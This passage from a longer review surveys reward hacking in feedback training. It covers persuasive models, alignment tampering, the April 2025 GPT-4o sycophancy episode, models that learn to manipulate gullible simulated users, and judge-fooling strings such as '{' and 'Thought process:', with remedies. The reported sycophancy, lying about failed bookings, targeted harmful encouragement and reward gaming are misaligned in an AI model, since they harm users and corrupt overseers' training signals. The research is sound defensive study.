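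Much of the advantage seems to come from making more claims. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and typing speed, this fell to about 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

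The study does not give an error rate for raters, because its participants were forming opinions, not grading answers, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. But a rater who reads a long answer packed with claims faces much the same difficulty. Among participants who returned months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not protect a training run, because the preference label records what the rater thought at the time.

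The study also gives some indirect evidence about rater diversity. The models' advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. It was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. A panel with a mix of ages and political views may therefore be about as easy to persuade as a uniform one. Shorter answers and tools for checking claims look more promising, though the study did not test them with raters.

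### A bias that comes with better answers

Raters can also reinforce an unwanted habit without being fooled. Suppose a model gives good advice only in answers that also praise a brand of car. A rater who cares only about the advice will keep choosing those answers. Preference labels don't record why the rater chose an answer, so a reward model can't distinguish a preference for the advice from a preference for the praise.

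The problem shows up in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let the reward be

r = a·q + b·m

where q is 1 for good advice and 0 for bad, and m is 1 if the answer praises the brand and 0 if it does not. Whenever the two answers differ, the winner has both features and the loser has neither, so the difference in reward is a + b. The labels can determine only this sum. A reward model with a = 3 and b = 0, which values only the advice, fits them exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 3, which values only the praise. More raters would give a better estimate of the sum without separating its parts.

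Raters who dislike the brand may not solve the problem either. If good advice adds 3 to a rater's score for an answer and praise for the brand subtracts 1, an answer with both still scores 2 higher than an answer with neither and wins about 88% of comparisons between them.

Hahm and colleagues call this process alignment tampering, because the model in training writes the responses that raters compare and so influences its own reward. The model need not know that it is in training. To study the process, they built the link between quality and bias into their starting model by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". Half of the responses were helpful and kept mentioning "AI", and half were unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it.

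As the rater, GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the best response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. But when two responses had similar content and only one mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the "AI" version the higher score in 76.9% of such pairs.

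Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling, which here meant picking the best of 16 responses, raised it from 20% to 60%. The responses also won more comparisons as mentions of AI became more common, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have seen steady progress. Nine other biases also grew under best-of-n sampling, including promotion of Tesla, praise of militarism and arguments for the model's own preservation.

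To find out whether people would produce similar labels, the researchers asked 20 raters to pick the best and worst of four responses for 50 prompts each. Only the best response mentioned "AI" in 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, and only the worst did in 1.31%. Human labels would therefore have had a similar skew. The survey did not test whether the raters liked the word itself. The training runs used GPT-4.1's labels rather than the raters'.

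A weaker link between quality and bias had a smaller effect. When the responses that mentioned "AI" were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, the share did not rise. Two ordinary models without the link also mentioned "AI" more often when they trained against a reward model with the skewed labels, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%.

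Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. Mild ones seem likely. For example, longer summaries often contain more useful detail, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues' reward model overvalued length more than its human raters did.

### Remedies that failed

Hahm and colleagues first tried four reward models from other developers. On matched pairs, all four scored the version without "AI" higher. Using any of them to pick the best of several responses still increased the bias, because the best responses available were the biased ones. Reinforcement learning might work better with such a reward model, since a policy could get higher rewards by producing good answers without the word. The researchers did not test this.

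They also tested three designs meant to make reward models harder to game. WARM averages the internal weights of several reward models trained with different settings. With WARM, the share of responses mentioning "AI" still reached 100%, and on matched pairs WARM chose the "AI" version 96.8% of the time, more often than the single reward model. As with an ensemble, averaging could not remove an error that every component model had learned from the same labels. The other two, InfoRM and RRM, try to filter out features irrelevant to quality. The share of responses mentioning "AI" reached at most 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but their policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% for WARM.

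Collecting fresh labels as the policy changed did not solve the problem either. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds and slowed clearly only in the fifth. By then, both responses mentioned "AI" in 64.52% of pairs, so in most comparisons the word no longer gave either response an advantage. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

Detection was a little more successful. The biased and unbiased responses formed two clusters in a language model's internal representations. A statistical test for such clusters flagged 50 of 200 prompts, compared with two for an ordinary model, but only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger phrase.

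### What different raters could change

The evaluators in the 2024 experiment made mistakes that other reviewers might have avoided. Someone who knew the passage well could have spotted an invented quotation, and someone who tested programs with large numbers could have found bugs in code that passed simpler tests. A panel that included such people could catch errors that the original evaluators missed.

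In the alignment-tampering experiment, raters were right to choose the better response. A teacher, a programmer and an AI judge would all have made the same choice, and their agreement would have strengthened the bias. The data lacked pairs of responses that were equal in quality and differed only in the suspected bias. Such pairs would isolate b in the formula above. Hahm and colleagues used pairs like these to measure bias in their reward models, and a developer could add them to the training data.

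People can write a sensible reason for a choice they never made, so asking raters to explain their choices, which seems a simpler solution, can produce unreliable answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the page that asked for a reason secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One praised the rejected response for its "specific and accurate information", although it contained factual errors. However, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, and some may have trusted the page over their own memory because it did not show the two responses side by side.

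Wu tested fifteen AI judges and found a different weakness. Nine almost always corrected a false statement about which response they had chosen, but when someone pressed them to change a choice they had actually made, most did, with a median rate of 91.4%.

Some raters may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that in 18.6% of cases, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

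Asking raters a narrower question, such as whether a response promotes a product, avoids some of these difficulties. The answers record the unwanted trait directly, so developers can penalise it separately from quality. This works only for traits that someone has thought to ask about, and few people would think to ask whether a model mentions AI too often.

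## The ChatGPT update that learned to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them almost whatever they said. Researchers call this sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Sycophancy was a known risk, and OpenAI already discouraged it in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models.

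OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context". The episode suggests that having a large and varied crowd of raters is not enough to make a reward hard to game.

### An extra reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second and longer account, explains that the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer.

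OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't describe the primary signal in this account or say how much weight each signal had.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, users' thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher, and those ratings have 30% of the weight. The frank answer leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Raising the ratings' weight to 35% reduces the lead to 0.25. If the weight stays at 30% but some other change widens users' preference for flattery to 4 points, the lead is 0.2. With both changes, the flattering answer leads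 by 0.1, and training starts to reinforce it.

### The decision to launch

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Neither check specifically measured sycophancy.

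Expert testers also talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as the Model Spec intends. Some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company launched anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

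Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who investigated the episode for the *New York Times*, give a partly different account. Three employees told them that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the precise fault, and the failure was that OpenAI gave their judgment too little weight. The reporters also link the decision to OpenAI's need to attract users and investors. In its own accounts, OpenAI describes misreading the evidence and does not mention commercial pressure.

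Sources also disagree about which version replaced the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the time, identifies it as a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was the version from late March 2025, which was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at science and coding.

### A taste that users share

Having many users did not help, because more ratings cancel out individual quirks but not a taste that most people share. Experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026 by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, provide direct evidence that many people like agreement. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They nevertheless trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again, according to Lee (2026),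 in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on the study.

ChatGPT's most vocal users, however, complained about the April update at once. They may have had different tastes from the people in the A/B test, but they were also judging the chatbot's general behaviour, whereas someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is reacting to one answer. People are less flattered when a chatbot calls them brilliant if they have seen it say the same to a dozen strangers.

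The episode is stronger evidence about the number of raters than about their variety. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from whoever chooses to click, and OpenAI didn't break them down by country, age or anything else in either of its accounts of the episode. A panel recruited to include people who dislike flattery might have done better. But recruiting by nationality or politics would help only if how much people like being agreed with varied by nationality or politics.

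### Asking a different question

Users could reward an answer simply for being pleasant, which favours flattery. The expert testers were few, but they had to consider whether the model was behaving as it should, and flattery counts against an answer by that standard.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that asking "which response is better?" builds sycophancy into the reward, because answers that agree with the user tend to seem better, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. This is too strong as a general claim. Comparing equally good answers that differ in how much they agree with the user would help separate agreement from quality, provided the raters do not themselves prefer agreement. If they do, as the Stanford results suggest many would, the argument holds and raters need to be asked a different question.

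OpenAI later did so for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The system card does not say who or what assigned the training scores. If the tests used a similar scorer, any flattery it overlooks could survive training and also go undetected in the tests.

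People tell this story because the testers were right. OpenAI has not said how often its testers found a model slightly off when nothing was wrong, so one case cannot show how reliable their hunches are. But it does show a problem with counting votes, because a handful of testers would have almost no influence if their judgments were averaged with thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their disagreement could matter only if OpenAI gave them the power to delay a launch. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

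### Asking later

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. A later rating can catch mistakes that an immediate one cannot. If a chatbot falsely says that it has booked a flight, the user may give a thumbs-up straight away, but not after arriving at the airport and finding no booking. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after the conversation and showing the evaluator the outcome before they give feedback, which is easier than collecting later ratings. In its theoretical analysis, this generally reduces misalignment. The simulation has to be realistic, because an evaluator who sees a falsely good outcome learns nothing about the real one.

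Feedback collected later can still reward flattery if it measures how much users like the chatbot. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, yet four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version. Asking users a month later whether they still enjoy the chatbot might reward flattery too. A question about whether they regret following its advice would be more likely to reveal harm.

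The timing of feedback can also reward unintended behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract "love" reactions, which users tend to give as they end a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn. The paper suggests seeking love reactions only among answers that score well for helpfulness, so that popularity cannot make up for a bad answer, as it can in the weighted sum that OpenAI used.

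### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

A varied crowd can create a weakness that a uniform one would not have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the cycle several times.

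When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, and it agreed with extreme political views. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drinking, violence and theft if the user wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The rest rewarded sound advice. Before each conversation, the model read a short profile of the user. Gameable users' profiles included traits such as being easily convinced. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and kept giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

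Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, and a harmful answer earns 1 point more than a good one from each of them but 1 point less from everyone else. Giving everyone harmful answers would earn a policy 960 points less than giving everyone good ones. But a policy that can recognise the 20 gains 20 points by giving harmful answers only to them. The other users' feedback therefore protects the gameable users only as long as the policy can't tell the two groups apart.

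Average scores hide this kind of failure. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A large, varied crowd of users also gives less protection than it seems to, because each answer is reviewed only by the user who asked for it, and sensible users never see what the model tells gullible ones.

The study used simulated users, so it gives little evidence of how common such targeting is in practice. OpenAI does not report it in its accounts of GPT-4o. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour in these settings, so the result is not limited to Llama.

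### Hiding who the reviewer is

If the problem is that the policy can recognize its reviewer, an obvious remedy is to hide who the reviewer is. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters already have some of this protection, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that are common enough among raters to raise its average reward.

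Removing user profiles is not enough to prevent targeting, because users reveal themselves as they write. In one variant, the researchers gave the model no profiles and made the opening messages of gameable and other users identical. After a little more conversation, the model gave harmful replies to 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others. Half of the users in this variant were gameable, so a wrong guess put less reward at risk than it would have if 2% were. Removing only the revealing details from a profile also fails if anything else correlates with them. When the only difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the profiles described people as gullible.

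A developer could have someone other than the user judge the answer. The policy would still see signs that the user was gullible, but exploiting them would not impress an independent reviewer. However, if doctors judge all the medical questions and programmers judge all the code, the policy can infer from the topic who is judging. Mixing the assignments would hide this, but some reviewers would then have less expertise in what they judge.

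Williams and colleagues tested a form of independent review in which GPT-4o-mini vetoed harmful conversations before they entered the training data. The veto often reduced harm but did not reliably stop it. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all, which was harder for the judge to detect as a problem. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped less than the veto, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

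Hiding identity also doesn't address a weakness that nearly all reviewers share, because the policy can flatter them without knowing who they are. For a product like ChatGPT, anonymity conflicts with personalisation, which OpenAI listed among its responses to the April episode. Memory of past chats lets a model suit its answers to the user, but it can also help the model identify whom to manipulate. In its second account, OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

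### Flattery since the rollback

Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that there was no easy fix and that the problem affected the whole industry. Later measurements support this, although GPT-5's scores show that training can reduce flattery substantially. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

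Users kept up the pressure, and some found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Other companies' models also flatter users. Lee writes that across the 11 models in the Stanford study, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the AI told users they were in the right 49 percentage points more often than people did. For about 2,000 stories in which most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

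Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported finding sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Questions on such subjects seldom have a known correct answer to check against, and the model often has only the user's own account to rely on.

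*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the model should not say what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

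## Predicting which flaws in an AI judge a model will exploit

A developer can show an AI judge thousands of bad answers before training starts and count how many it accepts. Such tests have found flaws much cruder than a bias towards flattery. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that a recent model marking maths answers accepted a lone opening bracket, "{", as correct on 85% of problems, even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

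A judge may have many flaws like this, but the policy usually exploits only one or two in a given training run. Lyu and colleagues found that testing the policy as well as the judge let them predict which flaw the policy would exploit first.

### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding. The researchers then tried ten such strings on other judges. On one set of factual and commonsense questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted "Thought process:" 73% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%.

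Lyu and colleagues found the same wide variation on 471 maths problems, including between newer models.

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

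The judges did not all have the same instructions, which may explain some of the differences. But Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 come from the same developer and had identical instructions, and one accepted the bracket on most problems while the other never did.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to these flaws. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the DeepSeek model in the table specifically to check answers. This version, R1-Distill-Verifier, scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original, but accepted "{" almost five times as often. In their training runs, the policy exploited the specialised judge but not the original. They also found that judges that give a verdict directly, such as xVerify, were harder to fool than judges that write out their reasoning first.

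### Exposure

A policy can't learn to exploit a flaw that it never stumbles on. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of responses the policy writes per step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 times per step. A pattern produced 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The more common pattern is therefore rewarded over four times as often, even though the judge is less likely to accept each instance of it.

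To test the idea, the researchers collected 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns included lone symbols, gibberish, the single word "True", fake system messages, commands addressed to the grader, and bare claims that the answer is correct.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that rarely produced any of the 14 patterns on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems matched one. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with empty answers that matched the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. A judge's false-positive rates therefore stayed the same in every run, while how often the policy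 produced each pattern varied.

In 24 of the 36 main runs, each of the three versions trained against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more runs tested whether the predictions carried over to three other judges, and the last three used a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses in which it fooled the judge had risen by more than 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

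The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest frequency in only two, and in five runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate alone still helps distinguish dangerous patterns from harmless ones. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, the exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate in 93.7% of possible pairings of an exploited pattern with an unexploited one, and higher exposure in 97.4%. Exposure helps most when a judge has several serious flaws and the developer wants to know which will matter first.

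The 12 successes are not fully independent, because they came from only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six new starting policies, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that predictions based on exposure would differ from predictions based on one of its two factors, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct for all six policies.

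It also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, exploitation began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure, and the model never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. By that rule, the model would start exploiting the pattern earning 3 rewards a step in the example above around step 90. The pattern earning 0.7 would need about 400 steps, more than the whole run.

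Exposure doesn't predict which response a policy will settle on. In two of the runs with new starting policies, the policy first learned to answer "{", which its judge accepted 69% of the time, and later switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time. Once most responses are empty and most of them earn reward, a pattern can spread further only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses.

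### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

The likely reason is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of eight responses to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response. If a share q of the eight responses earn reward, each of those has an advantage of

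√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, and that answer is empty, the empty answer's advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts four correct answers, the advantage falls to about 0.7.

Rejected responses get a negative advantage, so training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 65% of responses to easy ones. A pattern they accept 60% of the time therefore does much better than an ordinary attempt on hard problems, but slightly worse on easy ones, where training discourages it.

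In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set, and no pair showed the reverse. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources.

### What a second judge would change

Lyu and colleagues used one judge at a time, but their formula can also be used to predict the effect of adding a second. If an answer earns reward only when both judges accept it, the false-positive rate in the formula becomes the share of problems on which both accept the pattern.

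Suppose the policy answers "{" 2% of the time. With R1-Distill-Verifier alone, this earns 3.2 rewards a step. Adding xVerify, which almost never accepts the bracket, cuts that to 0.02 at most. Adding Qwen3.6 instead, which has the same flaw, leaves between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on how often the two judges accept the bracket on the same problems. Even the lower figure is above the level at which exploitation began in the experiment.

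Qwen3.6 would be a good partner against "Thought process:", however. At the same 2% frequency, adding it would cut the exposure from 3.1 to less than 0.2. The same two judges can be diverse for one flaw and redundant for another, so a developer has to compare them on the patterns that the policy is likely to produce. (Correlations between judges' errors on ordinary answers are a separate measurement.)

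Blocking only the most dangerous pattern does little to delay exploitation. In two extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, as a second judge without that flaw would. The policy exploited a different pattern only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two more runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern it had originally.

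Retraining the judge can remove many flaws at once. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled all of these openings incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges rarely accepted any of the ten test strings, although none had been in the added data. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers.

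### Exploitation without planted patterns

None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation. Even if the judge had accepted every empty answer, the policy's exposure in these runs would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low for exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which of the available flaws a small policy exploits first, not how often exploitation arises in normal training. Larger policies can find such flaws without planted patterns. The collapsed run described by Zhao and colleagues had none, and in experiments by Huang and colleagues, a policy with 7 billion parameters discovered both lone symbols and gibberish on its own.

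A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns that someone has listed, and many wrong answers follow no obvious pattern. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school maths problems with judges that did not see the correct answer. The policies learned to write fluent solutions that ended in the wrong number. In one solution, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Nobody had to plant such answers, because weak policies often make plausible mistakes.

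Training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on rewards from a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of test answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding the same policy for true correctness produced no detectable improvement, but its accuracy stayed at about 32% rather than falling.

Judges of similar size again differed considerably. Against this policy, the false-positive rate of a Qwen2.5 judge rose from 16% to 47%, that of a Llama 3.1 judge from 28% to 76%, and that of an OLMo 2 judge from 27% to 89%. The Llama and OLMo judges were almost equally easy to fool at the start, so a test before training would not have revealed the later gap between them.

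### Judges that mark against a rubric

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer. For these, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own.

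One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each response against its rubric. A second copy of the same model checked for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The feature was self-praise, a blessing phrase, certain words or a particular layout. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either medical questions or following instructions, and it exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

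| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise was rarer in good responses, so rewarding good responses discouraged it at first, and the policy took much longer to exploit it. The same process underlies alignment tampering, in which a habit spreads because it accompanies better answers. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the two failures are consistent with the idea that exposure matters,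 since the researchers suspect the policy produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

Exploiting the bonus made the model worse at its task. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The researchers also built an AI agent that searches training records for signs of gaming. Without seeing the separate bonus, the agent found all six cases and estimated their starting points to within 20 steps on average. The researchers did not test a way to prevent the gaming.

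Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with only their natural flaws. They trained policies against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models from different companies check the results. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of this credit that all three checkers rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

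The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but they were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges gave credit when a response met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the two judges as a pair, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that stronger and weaker judges make very different mistakes.

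Judges can also make the same mistake because they use the same rubric. With the rubric, the three checkers preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and very little penalised errors or irrelevant material. The policy had learned to write long, thorough answers with more false claims. Adding judges from other companies would not have helped while they all used the same rubrics.

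One remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to vary the rubric by leaving out about 30% or 50% of its criteria during training. This reduced gaming in policies with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, without measurably reducing performance on the tasks they trained for. Better judges do not always prevent gaming, even without a shared rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in training, describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' answers also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality.

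### Steering training away from narrow flaws

A developer can also change how the policy learns and leave the judge alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that true quality seldom changes much between two nearly identical answers. If the reward jumps when a policy adds a few brackets, the judge is probably wrong. Their method therefore penalises steepness in the reward. Training maximises

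J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient (how fast the reward changes as the policy's parameters change), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference shows which way the reward becomes less steep.

The researchers tested this on grade-school maths, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the share of test problems each policy solved.

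| Training | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI judge, drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularisation worked better than the usual drift penalty for both policies, but having a program check the answers worked better still. The researchers did not tune either safeguard for this task, so a different drift penalty might have narrowed the gap. The figures for the larger policy also come from single runs. Gradient regularisation let the smaller policy do as well with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge without the method, in about the same training time.

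The method is less suited to broad flaws. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could even favour a mistaken reward if that reward is high across a wide range of similar answers, although they didn't see this happen. A bias toward long answers might be such a flaw, because adding or removing a sentence changes the score only slightly. A second judge that does not overrate length would be a better defence.

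## Nine AI judges with the information of two

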